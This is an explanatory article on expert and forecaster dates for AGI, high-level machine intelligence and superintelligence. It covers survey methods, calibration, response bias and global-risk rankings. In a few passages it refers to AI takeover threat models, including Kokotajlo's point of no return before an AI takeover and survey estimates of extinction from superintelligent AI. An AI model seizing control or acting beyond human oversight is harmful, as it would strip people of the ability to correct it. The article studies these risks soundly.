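# Expert dates for superhuman machine intelligence: why they cluster and how far to trust them

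## What a forecast date for superhuman machine intelligence means

Forecasts of superhuman machine intelligence estimate when machines will outdo people at most or all of the work people do. AI researchers, company heads and professional forecasters all make them, usually as a single year, and they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 a panel of AI experts gave a median year of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely, AI that matches people across most mental work. Other forecasters gave dates in the early 2030s. In February 2026, the average forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus gave even odds of AGI by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

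The two dates differ partly because the panel and the Metaculus users disagree, and partly because they had different machines in mind. The panel's 2050 date also assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, by rough arithmetic, the year by which the panel gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving moves into the later 2050s.

### One point on a curve

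A forecaster who is unsure when superhuman machine intelligence will arrive has, at least implicitly, a curve in mind that gives the probability F(*t*) that it will exist by each year *t*. The curve starts near zero and never falls, but it may level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the technology might never arrive. The median year is the *t* at which F(*t*) = 50%, and it is usually the only part of the curve that appears in headlines.

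Surveys estimate the curve with two kinds of question. A fixed-probabilities question gives a probability and asks for a year, while a fixed-years question gives a year, often as a number of years from now, and asks for a probability. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used both in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. They asked mainly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Among researchers who got the fixed-probabilities question, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%.

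Counting from 2023, that gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2028, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073, leaving 10% beyond that. These figures do not mean that HLMI will arrive in 2043. The probability rises by an average of just under 3 percentage points a year between 2028 and 2043, and more slowly after that, so the chance of arrival in 2043 itself is only about 2%.

On a lopsided curve like this one, the mode, or most likely year, comes before the median. Confusing the two leads to misleading news stories, which the AI Futures Project complains about in much of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was built around a modal year, but two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had later medians at the time, 2028 and 2031 respectively. When the group released a new model, several newspapers compared the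 old mode with the new model's output at median settings and reported the difference as a change of mind.

Adamczewski would rather people gave two points, such as the 20% and 80% years, than the median year alone. That seems right. Two forecasters can share a median of 2043 even if one's 10% and 90% years are 2038 and 2050 and the other's are 2027 and 2150. A government would make quite different plans depending on which forecaster it listened to.

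### Which machine?

A forecast also depends on how the event is defined. Besides HLMI, surveys cover full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the pooled median year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, even though a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. Both terms refer to what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them to do it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives only a 50% chance that it will take less than ten years to go from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that does even half of them.

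HLMI has not always stood for the same thing either. In a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it meant *human*-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That is a much lower bar than every task. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) suggests how much the bar might matter. It polled people at three AI conferences in 2018, and their median forecast gave even odds that AI could automate 90% of current human tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50.

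AGI has no standard definition. For the 2026 panel, it meant a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The Metaculus definition has four parts, one of which requires robotics. 80,000 Hours consider it too strict because robots lag behind, and too lax because it leaves out long projects and original scientific insight. The forecasting company FutureSearch compared several well-known forecasters under one definition of AGI, but admitted that for some of them the fit was "a bit of a stretch". Some dates have no definition behind them. The last forecast in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, reads "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), Lee (2026)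 asks how anyone will judge a year later whether it was correct.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Respondents to the 2023 survey estimated the chance of something close to this, machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", soon after HLMI exists (AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full question). Their median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. A straight line between those points reaches 50% about 25 years after HLMI. A researcher who held all the median views and gave 2047 for HLMI would therefore have put even odds of superintelligence in the 2070s.

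Other people expect the gap to be short, because AI that can do AI research could build its own successors. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, date the steps separately. One step is an automated coder, meaning AI so good that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median dates were mid-2028 for the automated coder and about a year later for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland's were mid-2030 and around mid-2033. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, thought that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They put the probability of expert-beating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in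 2027*, objected to the step from automated research to expert-beating AI, arguing that evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is no evidence that the resulting system will master everything else, which may have to wait for data from fields outside AI.

The technological singularity is an even vaguer idea. It is a supposed point after which machine-driven change is too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Believers usually expect it to follow from AI that improves itself, but Naam (2026) is sceptical of that prospect in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. The closest question in the 2023 survey was about the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, after HLMI. The median answers were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. Popular accounts tend to ignore these distinctions. For example, Live Science's headline *AGI could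 now arrive as early as 2026* is followed by a line about the dawn of the "AI singularity".

### Arrival and danger

A different sort of date is the year in which AI becomes the dominant global risk, the one that contributes the most expected harm in a given period. Expected harm is the probability of each way things could go wrong multiplied by its severity, then added up. Whether AI is dominant therefore also depends on other risks, and the answer can change because of developments in nuclear arsenals or biological weapons, even if AI stays the same.

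Knowing when superhuman machine intelligence will arrive does not tell us when it will be too late to change the outcome. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several things people mean by a timeline, including the time until a capability exists, until it affects the physical world, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and until a visible takeover. These could be years apart and need not come in any particular order. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that the date to worry about is the point of no return, which might precede superhuman AGI by years. In one of his examples, weak and narrow systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that nobody can muster the political support to slow AI down. A comment in *update to samotsvety agi timelines*, a discussion of forecasts by the Samotsvety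 forecasting group, similarly warns against first asking whether AGI will come and then how dangerous it would be, because a catastrophe could happen without any system meeting the definition of AGI.

Arrival can also be likely while disaster is unlikely. The panel that gave 2050 as its conditional median for AGI also thought an AI-related catastrophe unlikely, with a 2% chance of one by 2050 and only 0.3% by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Multiplying the panel's median answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, twenty times the chance of catastrophe. Whether 2% makes AI the dominant risk depends on the estimates for other risks over the same years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models, allows such a comparison by showing total catastrophic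 risk alongside AI, biological and cyber risk.

### The same year or the same distance

Forecast dates can cluster in two ways. Forecasters may keep naming the same calendar year, such as 2045, whether they are asked in 2005, 2015 or 2025. Or they may keep naming the same distance, such as twenty years away, so the forecast year gets later as time passes. A survey taken on one day can't be used to tell these patterns apart, because everyone who says "2045" that day is also naming a distance. That requires forecasts of the same machine made on different dates. On a plot of the year named against the year of asking, a fixed calendar year appears as a horizontal line, and a fixed distance as a line that rises one year per year.

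The three surveys in the series that Grace and colleagues continued in 2023 allow a small test of such forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the earliest survey, from 2016. Its pooled forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years, or by 2061.

| Year of asking | If the calendar year stayed fixed | If the distance stayed fixed | Pooled median year for HLMI, from Grace and colleagues |
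|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2061 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2061 | 2067 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2061 | 2068 | 2047 |

The forecast date barely changed from 2016 to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. That fits neither a fixed date nor one that always stays the same number of years away, though there are only three data points. Individuals can also disagree widely while the pooled median stays stable. On the 2023 fixed-probabilities question, the middle 70% of answers for when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing ranged from 7 to 50 years away.

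Probability requires a forecast date to recede somewhat as years pass without HLMI, though a receding date may also reflect a bad habit. For example, the curve above has its 10%, 50% and 90% years at 2028, 2043 and 2073. If 2028 comes without HLMI and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the 10% chance assigned to the years before 2028 is gone, and the remaining 90% has to be scaled up to 100%. The new median is the year when the old curve reached 55%, around 2046 or 2047. In the five years since the forecast, the date has slipped by three or four. In the extreme case, a forecaster who sees a steady 3.4% chance every year will consistently say "twenty years away" until HLMI arrives. A receding date therefore isn't enough to show that a forecaster is reasoning badly. That depends on whether the forecaster's reasons account for how fast it recedes.

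The AI Futures Project's record of Kokotajlo's forecasts shows how easily a few snapshots can mislead. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. It then moved to 2028, to the end of 2029, and by January 2026 to December 2030, slipping by far more than one year per year, before moving earlier in April 2026. Someone who had checked only in December 2022 and January 2026 would have found AGI between four and five years away both times, and might have concluded that Kokotajlo always puts it that far off.

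### Calibration and discrimination

How far to trust these dates depends partly on the forecasters' skill at two separate things, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often events happen, so events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

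Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, five of which happen. Ada gives every event a 50% chance. Half of them happen, so Ada is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which half. Ben gives 80% to five events and 20% to the other five. Four of the 80% events and one of the 20% events happen, so Ben is also perfectly calibrated, and discriminates well between events that happen and events that don't. Carla gives 60% to the five events that happen and 40% to the five that don't. That is perfect discrimination but poor calibration. Carla's probabilities were much too close to 50%, since all of the 60% events happened and none of the 40% events did.

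Measuring calibration takes many forecasts of many events, and ten forecasts are too few. A perfectly calibrated person who gives each of five unrelated events an 80% chance will see exactly four of them happen only 41% of the time, so Ben's neat record is partly luck.

The arrival of HLMI is a single event that has not happened yet. More than 1,700 researchers answered the HLMI question in 2023, but that one event will settle all their forecasts. It will also settle all three points on each researcher's curve. If HLMI arrives in 2050, the same fact settles "10% by 2028", "50% by 2043" and "90% by 2073", so it can't show how often things happen when this researcher gives them a 50% chance. Until HLMI arrives, there is even less evidence for judging the forecasts. Someone who gave it a 2% chance of arriving in a particular year and someone who gave it 0.1% would both have expected that year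 to pass without it.

A single outcome can still count against a confident forecaster or favor one forecaster over another. If AI that outperforms experts arrives before 2028, someone who gave it a 50% chance will deserve more credit than someone who gave it 5%, having assigned ten times the probability to what happened. But that one outcome wouldn't show whether either forecaster is well calibrated.

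The usual way around the problem is to look at how forecasters did on other questions that have already been resolved, and hope that the skill carries over. Superforecasters, people with a documented record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, are the obvious candidates. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The definition was demanding, requiring cheap AI to fully substitute for human labor or transform the world as profoundly. Nobody had checked superforecasters' accuracy over a span that long.

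## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

*Forecasting AI Progress* counts 19 surveys that asked researchers when human-level machines would arrive, the first from 1972. In most of them, the median predicted year fell between 2035 and 2050, and in most of those since 2016 it fell between 2040 and 2070. The medians seem to agree roughly, but the surveys polled quite different groups of people and didn't all define a human-level machine the same way.

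### Polls before 2016

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, collected several small early polls before running their own. In one of these, from 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take for computers to show adult human intelligence. The most common answer, given by 25%, was more than fifty years. Another 19% said fifty and 17% said twenty (the published figures add up to only 62%).

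At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 123 people answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% said it would take more than fifty years, and another 41% said never. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave even odds of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040 and of one doing Nobel-level research by 2045. The difference probably reflects who was asked rather than a change of opinion in the field over three years, because most people who travel to a conference on AGI think AGI is possible, and many of the Dartmouth audience did not. A 2011 poll of 35 people at another conference had a median estimate of 2050.

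Müller and Bostrom polled four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They asked about HLMI, a term later surveys also used, but their definition was much less demanding. It required a machine to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents chose the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI would exist, or ticked "never".

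| Group | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
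| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the pooled median of 2040 is the same as the median for the AGI group, which sent in 42% of the replies. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. Müller and Bostrom summarized the result as "2040-2050", which represents the replies more fairly than 2040 alone.

### Conference authors from 2016 to 2023

Later surveys avoided choosing people by their interest in AGI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a 2016 survey sent to everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) replied. The survey also set a stricter standard for HLMI, which had to cover every task rather than most professions. The pooled forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. In 2017, the AI researcher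 Toby Walsh asked other experts an almost identical question and got medians of 2061 from AI specialists and 2065 from roboticists.

In 2019, Baobao Zhang's team surveyed authors from the same two conferences. Of the 2,652 they contacted, 524 (20%) replied, but 214 of those skipped the forecasting questions. The HLMI date comes from 289 people, or 11% of those contacted. Their median year was 2060, though they were forecasting the easier, human-level machine described earlier.

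AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) went back to the 2016 definition. The organizers contacted about 4,271 people who had published at the two conferences in 2021, and 738 (17%) replied. Only some of them were asked the HLMI question, and the 461 usable answers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. The 2060 median comes from the later journal article; the first summary gave 2059.

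In October 2023 Grace and colleagues tried to reach all authors from six publication venues. They had 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 replies, a rate of 15%. The 1,714 usable answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The 50% date was earlier than in the 2022 survey. Adding four venues doesn't explain the change, since forecasts by authors from the original two differed from the rest by about three months. Chance also seems unlikely to explain it, because the change was highly significant (p = .0001) among people who answered the fixed-probabilities question.

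Grace and colleagues also used a less direct method, asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level ability since they began working in it, and how long that had taken. They then extended each answer in a straight line. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 from the direct question. But a straight line ignores the acceleration that most respondents had noticed, and nobody knows how many areas would have to reach human level before a machine could do everything.

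These are still the largest surveys of their kind, but the answers in the journal article, which did not appear until October 2025, are now three years old.

### Forecasts from 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a survey that asks the same people for forecasts every month. The organizers chose its 339 experts themselves. LEAP also polls about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

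In LEAP's eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists whether more than half of the LEAP panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, in which year. The question used the definition given earlier, with its 90th-percentile professional and limit on cost. A footnote to the published results instead defines AGI as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is arguably harder. The forecast year is therefore when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, which could be a year or several years after it arrives, or before it does.

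The experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, their median date was 2050, but the range was wide, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, those figures become, very roughly, 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

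Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time. Its users forecast when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. According to Grace and colleagues, the median forecast was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in January 2025. The latest figure, which 80,000 Hours gave for February 2026, was 2033.

Some later reports are harder to compare with these. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but that is a view about policy and doesn't imply a date. The same month, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. This need not contradict the surveys, because "might" can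 describe a small probability. The pooled researchers of 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, and their median date was 2047.

### Do the dates stay put?

Here are the main results together. The number of years away is the median year minus the year of asking.

| Asked | Who answered the question | 10% year | Median year | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | – | 2045 (Nobel-level research) | 36 |
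| 2011 | 35 people at a machine intelligence conference | – | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | 2022 | 2040 | 27–28 |
| 2016 | 259 conference authors | 2025 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 289 conference authors (easier definition) | – | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 461 conference authors | 2029 | 2060 | 37–38 |
| 2023 | 1,714 authors from six venues | 2027 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2023 | Metaculus users | – | 2039 | 16 |
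| January 2025 | Metaculus users | – | 2031 | 6 |
| February 2026 | Metaculus users | – | 2033 | 7 |
| Spring 2026 | LEAP experts | – | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |
| Spring 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | – | 2047, if before 2100 | 21 |

Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when one asks. These surveys don't fit that pattern well. Excluding Metaculus, their dates range from 21 to 45 years ahead. The surveys of 2012–13, 2023 and 2026 are consistent with a 25-year rule, but the three in between are not.

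A fixed calendar year fits the forecasts from 2016 to 2022 much better, including those of the 2019 sample (2060) and Walsh's AI specialists (2061). AI Impacts described its 2022 timeline as "about eight years shorter" than in 2016, because 45 years had become 37. Six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved only two years, from 2061 to 2059.

Part of this stability may be a coincidence. The 2019 question set a lower bar, so respondents with unchanged expectations who read the definition carefully should have given a date earlier than 2060. Perhaps they had come to expect slower progress, which offset the lower bar, or perhaps they paid little attention to the definition and answered a vaguer question about human-level AI. The move from 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's poll to 2061 in 2016 is also hard to interpret, because the bar rose and the share of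 AGI enthusiasts among respondents fell at the same time.

The 2023 survey ended the run of forecasts at 2060. The pooled date moved 13 years earlier in 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and two widely signed open letters warned about AI. This shift is evidence against the idea that researchers repeat a date out of habit, but it doesn't show that the new date follows from better reasoning. It is also rather puzzling, because the shorter-term forecasts changed much less. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median years for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved earlier by an average of only one year. Almost the reverse happened between 2016 and 2019, when the HLMI date did not change but forecasts for 13 of 18 tasks moved earlier, including one for writing a bestselling novel that went from 2059 to 2034.

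In the 2019 survey, people who expected the specific tasks sooner did not tend to expect HLMI sooner. The team might have missed a weak relationship, since there were only about 36 forecasts per task, but many researchers don't seem to base their HLMI dates on the smaller advances they expect along the way.

The 10% years have moved less than the medians. In surveys spanning eleven years, they were 2022, 2025, 2029 and 2027, while the medians ranged across two decades. The time between a survey and its 10% year therefore shrank from about ten years to four.

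Metaculus users' forecasts have been less steady. Their median date for AGI moved eight years closer between 2023 and January 2025, then two years further away over the next thirteen months. Because the date moved back by more than the time that had passed, AGI was forecast to be slightly further off in February 2026 than a year earlier. The users may have had good reasons to change their forecasts, but the median can also move because new people join the site and others stop updating, even if no individual changes their mind.

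### Asking the same people twice

Most of these surveys have the same problem, because each drew a new sample. The 2019 team therefore also sent the original HLMI question to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. Their pooled median had moved from 2062 to 2076.

The forecast moved back by much more than the three years that had passed. Repeat respondents had first put HLMI 46 years away, and now put it 57 years away, in 2076. The new respondents, who were given the easier definition, forecast 2060. The gap might mean that the harder definition does matter after all, or that people who had been in the field longer had become somewhat less optimistic.

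The change among the 49 might also be noise, since the team's main tests found it wasn't statistically significant. When they split the group by type of question, the change was significant for people who had estimated probabilities for given years (p = 0.03) but not for people who had named years for given probabilities (p = 0.86). The 49 also weren't quite typical. Only 14% of those who replied the second time had taken their first degree in Asia, against 29% of those who didn't reply, and researchers educated in Asia tend to give much earlier dates. The sample can show that stable pooled dates may hide changes in individual forecasts, but it can't establish which way researchers in general were moving.

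LEAP is better suited to this kind of question because it surveys the same people each time. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters forecast the impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade (credit cards), level 8 one of the century (electricity) and level 9 one of the millennium (agriculture). The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered it by more than one, so many larger changes cancelled out in the averages.

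### Every community has its own dates

Forecasts that different groups made at about the same time could be twenty years apart. In summer 2022, conference authors put HLMI at 2060. Grace and colleagues list some forecasts from around then by people who specialize in the subject: 2039 from Metaculus, 2043 from the Samotsvety forecasting group, and 2040 from the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. These three dates fall within four years of one another, but they are not independent, since the people involved read much of the same material. Some of the forecasts were also for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as profoundly as the industrial revolution did, which need not be the same thing as AGI. In 2021, however, Holden Karnofsky, who also wrote about AI risk, had given 2060.

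Superforecasters used to be far more sceptical than any of these. In the 2022 tournament described above, they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. In 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave it an 80% chance before 2100, with half of that probability, or roughly 40%, falling by 2047. Some of the difference must come from the definitions, because the tournament's was harder to meet, and the groups were not identical. But the definitions would need to have a very large effect to explain a probability about three times as high for a date 23 years earlier.

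Superforecasters now give slightly earlier dates than experts on nearer-term questions as well. LEAP asked when an AI would be able to complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The superforecasters may be correcting for earlier underestimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the 18 months to October 2026 superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less.

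The biggest difference between groups of researchers is geographical. In 2016, the pooled forecast for HLMI was 30 years away among researchers whose first degree was from Asia and 74 years away among those whose first degree was from North America. For the two best-represented countries, China and the United States, the medians were 28 and 76 years. Neither citation counts nor years in the field predicted the date. The 44-year gap between the regions is larger than any change between surveys, so the overall date of 2061 was partly a compromise between two groups whose own dates were far from it. The gap was much smaller by 2023, when researchers educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. Nobody seems to have a good explanation for either the gap or its narrowing.

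Individuals within each group differ far more than the group medians do. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the median answer for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081 and the standard deviation was 153 years. A few people gave dates many centuries away, which raised the mean but barely affected the median. Another 4% said the chance would never reach 50%, and 16.5% said it would never reach 90%. The disagreement extends beyond a few outliers, since the middle 70% of answers in the 2023 figure given earlier ranged from 7 to 50 years away.

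AI researchers don't seem to know how much they disagree about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher on this question. Only 10% said "a lot", while 44% said "not much". Many of them must be wrong, because someone who expects HLMI in seven years and someone who expects it in fifty can't both be close to the typical view. Each may know mostly people who agree with them.

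### Who answers

Between 69% and 85% of the people invited to these surveys didn't reply. If people who care about AGI are more likely to answer, and also expect it sooner, the published dates will be too early.

Müller and Bostrom's poll was the most exposed to selection bias. Two of its four groups had attended conferences that the pair had organized or hosted, and these groups replied at the highest rates. The invitation carried their names and mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". To find out what other refusers thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random and pressed them by personal email. Only three answered. One expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) later than their group's median and two expected it earlier, but three answers are too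 few to show what the 28 thought, let alone the several hundred who had not replied. Some sceptics did take part. Asked which research approaches might lead to HLMI, 18% of respondents ticked the option that no method ever would. Yet only 4% said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%, so some respondents must have ticked boxes without much care.

Later surveys took more care to guard against response bias. The 2016 invitation didn't describe the survey's content, and the researchers compared respondents with a random sample of people who hadn't replied. Respondents had fewer citations on average (about 2,740 against 4,530) and had spent less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). These differences probably did little harm, since neither citations nor time in the field visibly affected HLMI dates. Region did affect them, but the mix of regions was similar in both groups.

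Critics still argue that the AI Impacts surveys suffer from response bias, and Grace and colleagues have responded. Their invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another, found that payment raised the response rate substantially, and then paid everyone. Payment should attract people with no particular interest in the subject. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so there was little of the dropout that removed 214 people from the 2019 forecasts.

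The survey team also compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied, and women 66% as common. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and people in Asia 84% as likely. Most of these characteristics had no significant relationship with HLMI dates, but people educated in Asia gave dates 11 years earlier. The low response from Asia therefore probably made the pooled date slightly too late, whereas critics suspect it is too early. People educated in Asia gave about 39% of the HLMI answers from researchers whose region was known. If they replied at 84% of the average rate, their proportionate share would be about 46%, and adding the missing seven percentage points would make the average date less than a year earlier.

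Comparing backgrounds can miss bias in who responded, because two people with the same job, country and citation count can hold opposite views about AGI, and those views may lead one of them to delete the invitation. Grace and colleagues' best evidence that enthusiasts and worriers were not heavily overrepresented is that only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive, and only 10.3% about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because those percentages count only the strongest available answer. According to an appendix to the same article, 1,113 people, 40% of all respondents, had thought either "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts. The invitations also linked to earlier surveys that had received wide press coverage, so recipients could easily find out what the questions would be about.

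This biases the dates only to the extent that interested people give different ones. In the 2019 survey, familiarity with AI safety did not predict a researcher's HLMI date. This evidence is somewhat indirect, but it makes a bias of several decades unlikely. A bias of a few years would be very hard to rule out with an 85% refusal rate.

LEAP and Metaculus don't have a response rate in the same sense. LEAP's organizers picked its experts, so its median depends on their choices. Metaculus users choose to take part, and because they forecast for fun, the site will attract people who find AGI interesting. Metaculus's dates have been earlier than the researchers' in every year when both were available.

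## Rankings of global risks

Rankings of global risks compare the threat from AI over some period, usually with threats such as war and disease. Unlike surveys that ask AI researchers when machines will arrive, few, if any, of these rankings give a year for superhuman machine intelligence or the technological singularity. Most cover periods that the organizers choose, such as the next ten years or the time until 2100.

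### From 30th place to 5th

For the World Economic Forum's annual *Global Risks Report 2026*, more than 1,300 experts judged a long list of threats over three periods: 2026, the two years to 2028 and the ten years to 2036. "Adverse outcomes of AI" came 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two lists. The Forum chose those periods, so the rankings do not establish that experts expect AI to become a leading danger between 2028 and 2036. If it had asked about five years and twenty, the same opinions would have led to headlines about 2031 and 2046.

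AI's rank also depends on how respondents rated the other risks. Geoeconomic confrontation, which includes sanctions and restrictions on trade and capital, ranked first over two years but 19th over ten, and each risk that falls below AI moves AI up one place. These drops explain only part of AI's climb, because respondents also gave it one of the largest increases in severity.

The World Economic Forum suggests two reasons for AI's low two-year rank. Respondents may see its dangers as still fairly distant, or they may count them as part of other risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. Which explanation is right matters a lot for dating the risk. Misinformation ranked second over two years and cyber insecurity sixth, so if respondents were counting AI under other headings, considerable worry about it already ranks near the top.

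AI ranked 8th for 2026 alone, but that list came from a different question. Respondents picked the one risk most likely to set off a global crisis that year, and 4% picked AI. With so many options, a small, worried minority is enough to put a risk in the top ten. The lists for the two longer periods use severity scores, which also reflect the lower ratings everyone else gave. AI went from 8th to 30th to 5th as the period got longer, and the initial drop probably has more to do with the question than with the danger.

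The Forum's chapter on AI covers jobs, society and global security, so its AI category isn't specific to superhuman machines. Someone could rank AI among the top risks for 2036 while believing that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a century away.

### The rest of the century

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the results of an informal questionnaire that went round a conference on catastrophic risks in Oxford that July. Participants gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These were the median answers:

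| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

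The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%. AI's rank depends on the death toll being considered. It is joint first for extinction, joint fifth for a billion deaths and seventh out of eight for a million. Participants seem to have thought that superintelligent AI would probably do no great harm, but that if it killed a billion people, it would go on to kill everyone.

All these estimates cover the period to 2100, which was then 92 years away. A participant who expected superintelligence in 2020 and one who expected it in 2095 could both have written 5%, so we can learn almost nothing from the answers about when AI would become dangerous. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and people who go to a conference about global catastrophes presumably worry about them more than most.

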